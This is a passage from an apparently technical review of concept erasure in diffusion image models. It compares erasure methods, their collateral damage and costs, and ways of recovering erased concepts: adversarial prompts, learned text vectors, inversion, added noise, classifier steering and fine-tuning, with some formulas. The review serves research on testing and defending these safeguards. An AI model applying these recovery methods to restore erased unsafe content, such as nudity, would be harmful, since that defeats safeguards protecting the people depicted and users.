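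*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* shows how much of this damage the usual tests miss. It covers 33 concepts (celebrities, artists' styles, characters and three kinds of unsafe content), with about 10,000 varied prompts for each. To measure damage to neighbouring concepts, it checks whether the edited model can still draw the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target. The table includes two methods new to this report: Receler, which trains a small added module, and Selective Amnesia, which borrows from research on how networks forget old tasks.

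| Method | Pictures still showing the target | Neighbouring words drawn | FID | Editing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 59% | 13.2 | – |
| UCE | 25% | 54% | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 30% | 53% | 14.2 | 37 |
| ESD | 14% | 26% | 14.5 | 106 |
| MACE | 15% | 31% | 15.3 | 140 |
| Receler | 9% | 32% | 15.2 | 100 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17% | 13% | 32.6 | 29,980 |

ESD removed more than half of the base model's ability to draw the neighbouring words but worsened its FID by only 1.3 points. A developer who reports only FID has hardly tested for this kind of damage.

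The average that makes UCE look like the best trade-off in the table combines very different results. UCE removed celebrities almost completely (0.1% of pictures still showed them) but only reduced unsafe content from 65% of pictures to 60%. Little damage is to be expected when a method changes so little. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence, because the benchmark detects characters and styles with an image-reading model that was right only about 83% of the time when the researchers checked it.

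UCE preserves a lot here and in the comparison of seven methods, but it came last in KPOP's experiment, probably because that experiment erased five objects at once and gave UCE no preserved concepts to limit changes to the rest of the matrix. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) describe this wider problem in *eval-unlearn*: researchers test methods on different datasets, with different measures and settings, which makes scores from separate papers hard to compare. Their software runs twelve methods through one pipeline with nine measures, so it should eventually settle some of these disagreements.

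### Neighbours, subclasses and stray attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed study of side effects, *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to get 5,056 prompts, such as "small red metallic chair", and generated four pictures for each. Erasing "car" should remove red cars and small cars without affecting buses or handbags.

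All six methods damaged concepts they should have preserved and only partly erased their targets. Before editing, a CLIP classifier found the requested concept in about 92% of pictures. For concepts that should have been preserved, editing lowered this rate to between 53% (SPM, which trains small adapters) and 67% (UCE), with the most damage to concepts close to the target. For example, every method failed to draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". For the target and its variations, the rate fell to between 23% and 34%, and every method still drew a red bird after erasing "bird".

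These losses are much larger than those on unrelated concepts in the comparison of seven methods, where UCE still scored 75%. This may be partly because the model can get more wrong when a prompt has three attributes. Users do write prompts like that, so I don't think this makes the result less relevant, but it does mean that a test with "a photo of a chair" will understate the damage an edit does.

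*EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, supports the finding about neighbours, using the base model as a control. Outside the unsafe-content category, the base model drew concepts similar to the target as well as randomly chosen ones. The edited models were consistently worse at the similar ones, so the gap must come from the edit and not from the similar concepts being harder to draw.

Erasing a broad category often leaves its members intact. Saha and colleagues erased eleven categories, including "vehicle" and "food", and then asked for members such as bicycles and pizzas. For eight of the categories, the edited models still drew the members in roughly 80% or more of the pictures. For the other three (accessories, kitchen items and indoor items), the figure ranged from 57% to 82%. A developer who wants to block a category therefore has to list its members, and erasing each additional member risks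 damaging related concepts.

Erasing an object can also shift its attributes onto another object. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, one edited model removed the bench and drew a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues measured this with prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and none to a second object. The attribute already appeared on the second object in 35% of the base model's pictures, and this rose to between 52% and 61% in the edited models' pictures. Their attention maps suggest that the word "wooden" still influences the picture, and that its influence moves to the bird when the bench is gone. The usual scores would miss this error because a wooden bird still counts as a bird.

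Erasing the variations of a concept one after another suppressed it better than erasing them all together. After edits that covered all the variations of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches. But the comparison covers only how well each approach removed the target. Erasing the variations in sequence may have damaged other concepts more, since ESD is known to do more damage when it erases artists one by one.

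The trade-off is easy to see when a prompt includes several erased concepts. Ko and colleagues tested pairs of cartoon characters and also checked whether everything else in the prompt still appeared. EraseAnything hardly ever removed the characters and kept 93% of the other items. MACE removed them more often but kept 81%. MOSAIC removed them most often and still kept 93%, probably because it edits only part of the picture. This suggests that some of the damage from other methods is avoidable if the developer accepts slower image generation.

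### Computing and running costs

Editing times vary by a factor of several hundred thousand. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* reports that, on one GPU, UCE took about six seconds, Concept Ablation between 15 minutes and an hour, ESD under two hours, and Selective Amnesia about three weeks. These times include preparing the training data, which is probably why the Concept Ablation figure is higher than the five minutes per concept reported in its own paper. Two hours is reasonable for a single edit but less so for a company with a new request every day, which would benefit most from closed-form methods such as UCE.

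Bui and colleagues don't report a time for KPOP, but the losses allow a rough estimate. KPOP and ESD both take 1,000 steps. Each KPOP step needs three predictions from the network being trained and two from the frozen base model, while each ESD step needs one from the network being trained and two from the frozen model. If a prediction with training takes about three times as much computation as one without, KPOP takes a little over twice as much as ESD, not counting the generation of partly denoised pictures, and still finishes in an afternoon.

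Added generation time matters more, because it affects every picture a user makes. An edit that only changes existing weights doesn't slow generation. Many methods work differently, and *EMMA* found that most of the five it tested made generation 2 to 10 times slower, presumably because of added modules or extra steps. For a scene with two erased characters, MOSAIC makes three predictions instead of one at each of its first 21 steps.

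After a concept is hidden, people without the key run the edited model with ordinary code at ordinary speed. Key holders need the key file and the changed cross-attention code. With the default settings, one small layer then attends to 847 rows instead of 77, at only 64 locations in the picture, so the extra computation should be too small to notice. Without hiding, a developer who wants to offer the concept to only some customers would have to store and serve a whole second model.

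The larger drawback of hiding is that the developer has to manage the key, which means deciding who gets it, delivering it safely and trusting each recipient not to pass it on. The key is a file, so a copy works as well as the original, and a customer who runs the model offline leaves no record of using the key. If the key leaks, the developer can train a new one in a few hours, but it comes with new weights, which have to replace the old ones on every customer's machine.

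Finer control over hidden concepts requires more keys. The 2024 version of KPOP trains one key for all the hidden concepts, so a leaked key unlocks all of them. In the 2025 version's notation, each concept has its own key, which would limit the damage from a leak and let a developer sell access to one character at a time. But a studio with 50 characters and 20 licensees would have to track up to 1,000 permissions, and it couldn't withdraw any of them without replacing the model.

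## Can an erased concept be brought back without changing the weights?

A developer who erases a concept keeps no special input for restoring it, but other people can search for one, and they succeed with most of the erasure methods described so far. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports the broadest set of tests. Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects (including churches, cassette players and garbage trucks) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran several probes, which are tests for a suppressed concept that use something other than its ordinary prompt.

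The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept. The first column uses the ordinary prompt. For the others, the researchers trained a text vector to produce the concept, searched for an adversarial prompt, used the unedited base model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, or added noise during generation. The base model scores about 78% with ordinary prompts.

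| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned vector | Adversarial prompt | Begun by base model, 5 steps | Begun by base model, 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
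| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

All seven methods look successful when tested only with ordinary prompts, and UCE is less than five points behind the best. The methods differ by up to 70 points when tested with the probes.

### Searching for another input

The simplest way to bring back an erased concept is to describe it in different words, which requires only a text prompt. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives the example of a banana, which a user can also request as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". If the model then produces a banana, its weights must still contain what it needs to draw one, because the prompt contains no picture of a banana.

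Someone who has the weights can automate the search. UnlearnDiffAtk, the source of the adversarial prompts in the table, searches for a string of tokens that makes the edited model draw the concept. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, describe such attacks as searching for a prompt that brings the edited model's noise predictions close to the original model's. The resulting prompt may look like gibberish. The search takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues ran it on only 30 prompts per concept.

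Textual inversion doesn't require the input to consist of real tokens. Here the tester trains a vector for a made-up word on the edited model instead of the base model. Pham and colleagues were the first to show broadly that this recovers erased concepts, in a 2024 study that preceded their work on task vectors. Later papers call their attack CCE. The tester needs the model's weights, example pictures and a way to insert the new vector into the text encoder.

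In tests by Lu and colleagues, a learned vector raised the detection rate for UCE from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the base model's score. The algebra behind the two-dimensional example left open whether the text encoder could produce the vector that undoes UCE's edit. Textual inversion works through the encoder, so it seems the encoder can get close enough to that vector, at least from a made-up word.

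RECE extends UCE by also erasing inputs that still produce the concept. Under adversarial prompts, the concept's detection rate is 7.2% for RECE, compared with 26.8% for UCE. But a learned vector still recovers the concept in 58.2% of RECE's pictures. Prompts are limited to a fixed list of tokens, while a learned vector can lie anywhere between those tokens' embeddings. A defence can therefore block most of the prompts an attacker would find and still fail to block many of the vectors.

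Searching for a learned vector allows more freedom than searching for a prompt, but it isn't always more effective. Against erasure by gradient ascent, a learned vector reached 0.6%, the same as the ordinary prompt, while adversarial prompts reached 6.5%. Adversarial prompts also did better than learned vectors against erasure by task vectors. The two searches start and can get stuck in different places, so if one fails, that is weak evidence that the other would.

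### Combining several prompts

Classifier-free guidance adds the difference that a prompt makes to the model's prediction without text. Someone who controls the sampling program can add several such differences, each with its own weight $\alpha_i$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t) + \sum_i \alpha_i\left[\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_i, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t)\right]$$

No single prompt $c_i$ has to name the concept, because only the sum has to point towards it. The tester chooses the prompts and their weights, and doesn't need example pictures or the base model.

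Lu and colleagues didn't test this route, but the formulas suggest that ESD is vulnerable to it. ESD trains the edited model so that the difference for "church" is the reverse of the base model's. A perfectly trained ESD model would therefore still contain the exact direction towards churches. Real training only approximates this target, so how much of the direction survives would have to be tested. Recovery by this route would be strong evidence of avoidance, since the tester adds only arithmetic on the model's own predictions.

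### Supplying part of the picture

Inpainting is an ordinary editing feature: the user supplies a picture with a hole and the model fills it. If a company offers the feature online, people who don't have the weights can use it to try to recover an erased concept. Lu and colleagues masked the centre of pictures of each erased concept and had the edited models complete them.

The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures across all seven methods, compared with 78% for the base model. These figures may overstate how often the models restored the concept, because the classifier saw the whole picture and the mask covered only about 19% of it. If a steeple stands outside the mask, the picture can count as a church even when the model fills the masked area with grass.

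The CLIP scores are more informative, because Lu and colleagues computed them only inside the mask. The base model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7, with standard deviations of two to three points. The order is plausible, but the gaps are small. A successful completion is also limited evidence that a concept survived erasure, because a model can continue brushstrokes or stonework across a gap by matching the surrounding image, which takes less knowledge than generating a Van Gogh from scratch.

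In the other visual probe, the base model runs the first few denoising steps for "church" and the edited model runs the rest. This requires control over the sampling program and a copy of the base model, so it has little practical use for an attacker, who could simply let the base model finish. It is useful as a test because it shows whether the edited model can complete a picture of the concept without having to start one, whereas an ordinary prompt requires both.

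After 5 of 50 steps the array is still mostly noise, yet ESD-x still produced a recognisable concept in 37.8% of pictures from that point, and RECE in 36.5%. STEREO, which resists both kinds of text search, produced one in only 3.2% of pictures after 5 steps but 21.2% after 10. Much of the edits' effect evidently comes early, when the prompt determines what the picture will contain, and they often don't prevent the model from finishing a picture in which the concept has begun to form.

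The 10-step figures come from the preprint. The project page for the final NeurIPS 2025 version describes the same probe but lists only RECE as a surprising failure, so the result for STEREO is somewhat less certain.

### Adding noise along the way

A tester can also keep the ordinary prompt and use the noise probe, which adds some random noise back after each denoising step. The extra noise exposes the edited model to a wider range of partly denoised images, and it may generate the erased concept from some of them. The tester needs control over the sampler but doesn't need gradients, example pictures or the base model.

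Lu and colleagues recovered concepts this way in 30.7% of pictures for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. For the same prompt and starting noise, the probe sometimes brought back a church when both kinds of text search had failed. The preprint's text reports this for gradient ascent and STEREO, but the project page reports it for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u.

The usual near-zero scores come from a sampler that adds no randomness after the start. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues switched to DDPM, an older sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at every step, and the concept returned in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. This experiment may matter more in practice because users routinely choose samplers and could bring an erased concept back without intending to. Researchers who report a suppression rate should at least name the sampler they used, and preferably test more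 than one.

The additional gain from extra noise is harder to judge because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt at various noise levels and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, about 96% of prompts would succeed at least once in 24 attempts. The actual rates are far lower, so the successes probably cluster on particular prompts and concepts, or the heavier noise spoils many pictures.

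The paper also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero of appearing. The proof assumes that traces of the concept survive in the model, which is what the probe is meant to test. Most of the remaining argument holds for any model, since random noise can in principle push the array anywhere. Evidence that traces survive therefore has to come from how often the concept returns.

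### Steering with a classifier

The final version of the paper adds a probe that pushes the picture towards the concept directly. The tester trains a small classifier $f$ to estimate, from a noisy latent array, whether the picture will contain the concept. At each step the sampler then moves the array in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(f(z_t, t),\, 1\big)$$

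Here $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the classifier's error if the correct answer is "yes", $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level and $s$ sets the strength. The project page describes the method but gives no results. A third-party summary of the final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives detection rates of 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE and 3.7% for gradient ascent. When noise is also added, the rates are 75.6% for UCE and 73.3% for ESD-x, both close to the base model's, and 20.3% for STEREO.

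The tester needs labelled examples and access to the array at every step. The edited model still does all the denoising, so success suggests that it can draw the concept when something other than the prompt guides it. However, the classifier adds outside information because it was trained on pictures of the concept.

### Inverting a picture without text

Some samplers add no randomness after the start, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. Inversion runs the generation process backwards from a picture, such as one of a church, to search for the starting noise that produces it.

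Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the noise schedule's signal level, so that a picture's latent array $z_0$ becomes $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ when someone adds noise for step $t$. To go one step from picture to noise, the tester has to solve

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t), \qquad a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t / \bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

where $b_t$ is another number that the schedule fixes. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides, because the network has to predict the noise in an array that the tester hasn't found yet. The standard shortcut is to give the network $z_{t-1}$ instead and accept a small error.

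*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortcut fails in two ways on an edited model. If the prompt is "Van Gogh style", the edit counteracts the reconstruction. An empty prompt mostly avoids this, but the errors accumulate over the steps, and the result resembles the original painting without its style.

TINA keeps the empty prompt and removes the shortcut. At each step, it minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation to find an array $z_t$ that satisfies it. The edited model then regenerates the painting from the noise found at the end of the search, still without text. The tester needs the weights, the ability to compute gradients through the denoiser, and a picture of the concept.

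This route bypasses every defence that works on the text. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists, but their next paper showed that this claim was too strong.

### Could the concept have come from outside?

In August 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *TINA+* that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialised diffusion model reproduce the target picture. Such a model has learned nothing, so the picture must have come from the inversion search.

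An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. The inversion equation then reduces to $z_t = a_t z_{t-1}$, and multiplying the steps together gives

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z_0$$

The "starting noise" is a faint copy of the picture. Generation multiplies it back up to full strength, which reconstructs any picture perfectly. A randomly initialised network won't behave exactly like this, but it can fail in a similar way. The starting array in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent picture itself, so it has room to store the whole picture.

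The faint copy has a telltale property. If $d$ is the number of entries, a properly noised picture has an expected squared length, or energy, of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d$$

Near the end of the inversion the second term dominates, so the energy should be close to 16,384. The faint copy contains only the first term, so its energy is far lower. TINA+ penalises paths whose energy drops well below the expected value. Xiang and colleagues report that this penalty suppresses the spurious reconstructions in their random-network control, and that TINA+ still recovers concepts in tests of twelve erasure methods.

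In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky (2025) tested nine erasure methods on six concepts. The edited models still generated high-quality pictures of the erased concepts, from starting arrays about as likely as those for ordinary pictures. One might reasonably call a concept gone if only very unlikely starting arrays could produce it, so these results suggest that the concepts remained in the models.

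The right standard here is "as likely as", not "at least as likely", because the probability density of random noise is highest at zero. By density alone, the faint copy would look more likely than genuine noise. Comparing the arrays with those of ordinary pictures can reveal such a copy.

Weng (2026), in *ErasureBench*, adds a different control by inverting pictures with and without access to the edited model. With access, the recovery rate exceeded 50% in nearly every category, including birds and trucks. Without access, it still exceeded 50% in most categories when the prompt was empty. A search that doesn't use the edited model can't exploit its quirks, so they are not the main explanation for the recovery.

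None of these controls fully resolves the objection. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, which the model was never trained on. A general-purpose image model can evidently reconstruct many pictures from typical-looking noise by combining shapes and textures it learned from other images. So reconstructing one Van Gogh doesn't show that the model still has a concept of his style that it could use to generate new paintings.

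The most direct control would be a model trained normally on everything except the concept. If inversion also reconstructs churches from a model trained without them, its success on an edited model is little evidence about whether erasure worked. Training such a version of Stable Diffusion would be very expensive, but a cheaper first test could use the handwritten digits from Pham and colleagues. Researchers could train one model on all ten digits and then erase the 0, train another without any 0s, and run the same search on both.

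The objection is weaker against learned text vectors. A single word's vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, about a twentieth as many as the starting noise, and it has to work with new starting noise each time, so it can't simply store one picture. It could still assemble something church-like from parts, such as a large stone building with a pointed tower, but that is harder to imagine for a French horn.

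Lu and colleagues ran the same search, with the same kind of example pictures, on all seven edited models. If the vector could bring in a concept by itself, it should have done so in every model, but it reached only 6.2% after the task-vector edit. The 0.6% after gradient ascent is a less convincing control, because that edit also badly damaged unrelated concepts and might have disabled the search. The task-vector edit did less general damage, so it is a better comparison, though an imperfect one.

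Recoveries with noise alone are the hardest to explain away, because the tester supplies only the ordinary prompt and random numbers, and the only outside help is CLIP's choice among finished pictures. DDPM's 13% to 20% apparently didn't need a specially designed probe. For UCE and both forms of ESD, these recoveries make a strong case that the concept is still in the model, even without the results from optimisation and inversion.

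### Defences and what they cover

Many defences search for inputs that still produce the concept, as an attacker would, then train the model not to produce it from those inputs, and repeat. RECE, STEREO and the adversarial training method AdvUnlearn all work this way.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these defences and introduces another. For Van Gogh's style, the table gives the percentage of attempts that a style classifier recognised as Van Gogh. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk, the learned vectors from CCE and the inversions from TINA+. The last column is the FID on everyday captions, where lower is better.

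| Model | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned vector | Text-free inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 77 | 14 | 72 | 14.0 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

AdvUnlearn stops nearly all adversarial prompts, but a learned vector recovers the style in 44% of attempts, not far below the same attack's 60% on the base model. STEREO resists both kinds of text search, as it did in the earlier experiments, but not inversion. A developer who tested either model only with adversarial prompts would wrongly conclude that the style was gone.

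Adversarial prompts recovered concepts erased with RECE in 7.2% of cases in the tests by Lu and colleagues, which were mostly on objects, but in 64% of cases here. Both studies used the same attack but different concepts, classifiers and test prompts. Because RECE's measured robustness depends on the test, a developer who wants to erase a style shouldn't rely on figures for objects.

Training against attacks also tends to damage other concepts, but Chatthee and colleagues argue that much of this damage is avoidable. They treat STEREO's search and erasure as separate modules and blame the damage mainly on the erasure. Their replacement for the erasure module edits the key and value projections so that the new output for, say, "Grumpy Cat" differs sufficiently from the old one but keeps a set share of its original similarity to a broader concept such as "cat". The search module could then supply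 further inputs to erase. Dividing the problem this way is sensible, but the method doesn't itself train for robustness.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* broadens the description of the concept instead of using adversarial search. Its method, Diversified Unlearning, combines the target's name with many everyday contexts. To erase a celebrity, for example, it trains the model to treat "the celebrity waving" as "a man waving", and does the same for a range of other scenes. For methods that edit attention layers, training on whole sentences would also erase the waving, so the developer mixes the contexts only into the vectors of the name's tokens and leaves the surrounding tokens' vectors unchanged.

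The method can be added to existing erasure techniques. It made three attacks less effective: an automated prompt search called Ring-A-Bell, a set of attacks aimed at copyrighted characters, and a noise-based attack. It should help most against rephrasing, which it trains on. None of the three attacks learns a continuous text vector or inverts a picture, so they don't test the kinds of attack against which RECE and AdvUnlearn did worst.

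VisualErase, published in October 2026, trains on pictures rather than on a wider range of text. For Van Gogh, Xiang and colleagues took 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, keeping the scene and layout. Let $z_{\text{src}}$ be the latent array of the original and $z_{\text{ref}}$ that of a realistic version. They add noise to the original to get $z_t$, then work out which noise prediction would make the model recover the realistic version instead:

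$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The edited model learns to make this prediction both with the original prompt and with an empty one. Training with the empty prompt distinguishes the method from ESD and Concept Ablation, which leave the prediction without text largely unchanged. Inversion exploits this. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic versions close to those of the base model.

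Seven attacks, including the three in the table, failed to recover Van Gogh's style. The most successful attack recovered a celebrity's face 8% of the time. These are the best results of any defence discussed here, and the FID is only slightly worse than the base model's. However, they come from the group that designed TINA+, and nobody has yet had much time to design an attack specifically against VisualErase. Nearly all the percentages for Van Gogh are even numbers, which suggests about 50 attempts per attack. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

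It is also unclear whether VisualErase removes the style from the model or makes the model avoid it more thoroughly. The edited model has to turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic scene and leave a noisy realistic scene as it is. To do that, it presumably has to distinguish the two, so it may now use some of its original information about the style to detect what to avoid. Training on noised paintings should help it withstand probes that start from a half-finished picture, but none of the seven attacks started from one, added noise during generation, or steered with a classifier.

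## Can fine-tuning bring an erased concept back?

The probes described so far leave the edited weights unchanged, but many people who download an open model change them by fine-tuning it on images of a pet, a product or a house style. Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept in two ways. In deliberate restoration, someone trains the model on the concept to recover it. In resurgence, the concept returns after someone trains the model on something else.

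Deliberately restoring an erased concept adds little risk when the base model is public. Someone whose edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 no longer generates churches can download the original. Restoration matters mainly when the developer has released only the edited weights.

Resurgence affects even people who wanted the concept erased. A publisher of children's books might choose a model with nudity erased, fine-tune it on its own illustrations, and see no reason to test for nudity again. If the fine-tuning brings nudity back, anyone who downloads the publisher's version gets a model that can generate it. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) asks who would be responsible in such a case, the developer whose erasure didn't last or the user who unknowingly reversed it.

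### Training on something else

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In separate edits, they erased 100 celebrities, three objects (automobiles, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and four kinds of unsafe content. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they used SDD, which resembles ESD; EraseDiff, which solves two nested optimisation problems; and SalUn and SHS, which find and train the weights that matter most for a concept.

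They then fine-tuned each edited model on other pictures of the same general kind, usually for 1,000 steps. After erasing celebrities, for example, they used 250 pictures of ten people who weren't on the erased list. After erasing objects, they used pictures of other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters. The table shows the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the erased concept, before and after this training.

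| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
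| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The detector recognises just over 99% of the celebrities that the unedited model draws, so ESD's 95.0% means that its erasure of celebrities was almost completely reversed. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE stayed below 1%.

The entries for SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content provide little evidence about resurgence, because these methods had hardly erased the concepts before fine-tuning. The Iron Man scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests roughly 30 pictures per score, so a score of 10% would mean three pictures.

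In the celebrity experiments, the fine-tuning images were more closely related to the erased concepts than Suriyakumar and colleagues' description of them as "seemingly unrelated" suggests. The images also showed celebrities, and the prompt "A portrait of [name]" appeared in both training and testing. The researchers also generated the images instead of collecting photographs. If they used an unedited model, as seems likely, the training would have pulled the edited model back towards the original's general behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few photographs of a teapot may therefore have a much weaker effect.

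In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned on less closely related material. They erased golf balls, Van Gogh's style, celebrities or sexual content, then fine-tuned the edited models on ten concepts in sequence. They report that erased concepts return even with general or unrelated prompts, so a shared subject doesn't seem necessary. They also describe what they call mapping-based methods as unstable and tentatively explain why. If that label includes UCE, which maps each concept to a destination, their finding is hard to reconcile with UCE's near-perfect stability in the table.

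An erased object can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention it, which the user has no way to anticipate. After one round of erasure and fine-tuning, a prompt for an airplane produced an automobile, which was one of the erased objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental resurgence and checked for it with 2,000 prompts. It was rare. The highest rate for any method was 0.77%, or about 15 pictures, and EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had no cases.

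### What makes a return more likely?

For ESD, the concepts returned more strongly when the researchers had erased more of them at once, but the other six methods showed no such trend. For UCE, training a LoRA brought nothing back, and even training all the weights had only a tiny effect, so the table reports UCE results from the harsher test of training all the weights. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps on 250 pictures started to bring them back.

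Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the noise prediction is a matrix multiplied by the noisy picture. Here, erasure sets the matrix to zero in the directions that belong to the concept. They conclude that the concept inevitably returns to some extent whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with those directions.

One direction is enough to see what this analysis can show. Let $w$ be the weight in an erased direction, so $w = 0$ after erasure, and let the noisy picture in that direction be $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. If the fine-tuning pictures have variance $s^2$ in that direction, the loss $\mathbb{E}\,(w x_t - \epsilon)^2$ is smallest at

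$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t s^2 + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

This is never zero, so training moves the weight away from zero whatever the pictures contain. If they contain nothing in the erased direction, then $s^2 = 0$ and $w^* = 1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The model then treats everything it finds in that direction as noise and removes it, so the concept doesn't return even though the weight does. The analysis therefore shows that erased weights don't stay at zero, but not that the model draws the concept again.

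A simpler explanation might be that fine-tuning repairs collateral damage. Erasing 100 names with ESD probably weakens the general link between names and faces, and training on ten other names strengthens that link again, including for the erased names. This explanation would also account for ESD's erasures becoming less stable as the list of concepts grows. UCE did much less harm to neighbouring concepts in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, so fine-tuning would have less to repair. MACE fits the explanation less well, because it harmed neighbours nearly as much as ESD did but showed much less resurgence. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE resists resurgence because it maps a name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", while MACE edits the words around the name and then adds fine-tuning.

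Learned text vectors recovered concepts more often after UCE than after any other method in the tests described earlier, so UCE's stability under fine-tuning doesn't mean that it removes concepts. UCE can be a sensible way to keep fine-tuning from accidentally bringing a concept back, but a poor defense against someone searching for another input that recovers it.

### Restoring a concept on purpose

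In the first version of *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang tried to reverse ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two kinds of fine-tuning. One was DreamBooth, using example pictures of the erased concept. The other turns ESD's own objective around. For a church, with $c_e$ as "a photo of a church" and $c_a$ as "a photo of a building", it trains the edited model towards

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_a, t) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

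where $\gamma$ sets the strength. ESD subtracts the difference that the concept's name makes, and this target adds it back.

The researchers erased ten objects and measured how often a classifier recognised them. The table gives the average percentage over all ten and the figures for churches alone.

| Stage | ESD, ten objects | ESD, churches | UCE, ten objects | UCE, churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
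| Base model | 74.9 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| After erasure | 0.5 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 25.0 |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0 | 40.5 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7 | 74.5 | 48.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's text gives an average of 59.03% for reversed ESD on UCE models, but the ten individual scores average 48.8%. Fine-tuning a model to restore the cassette player took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD, on a single consumer graphics card. The classifier recognised only 6.75% of the base model's cassette players, so there was little to restore in this case.

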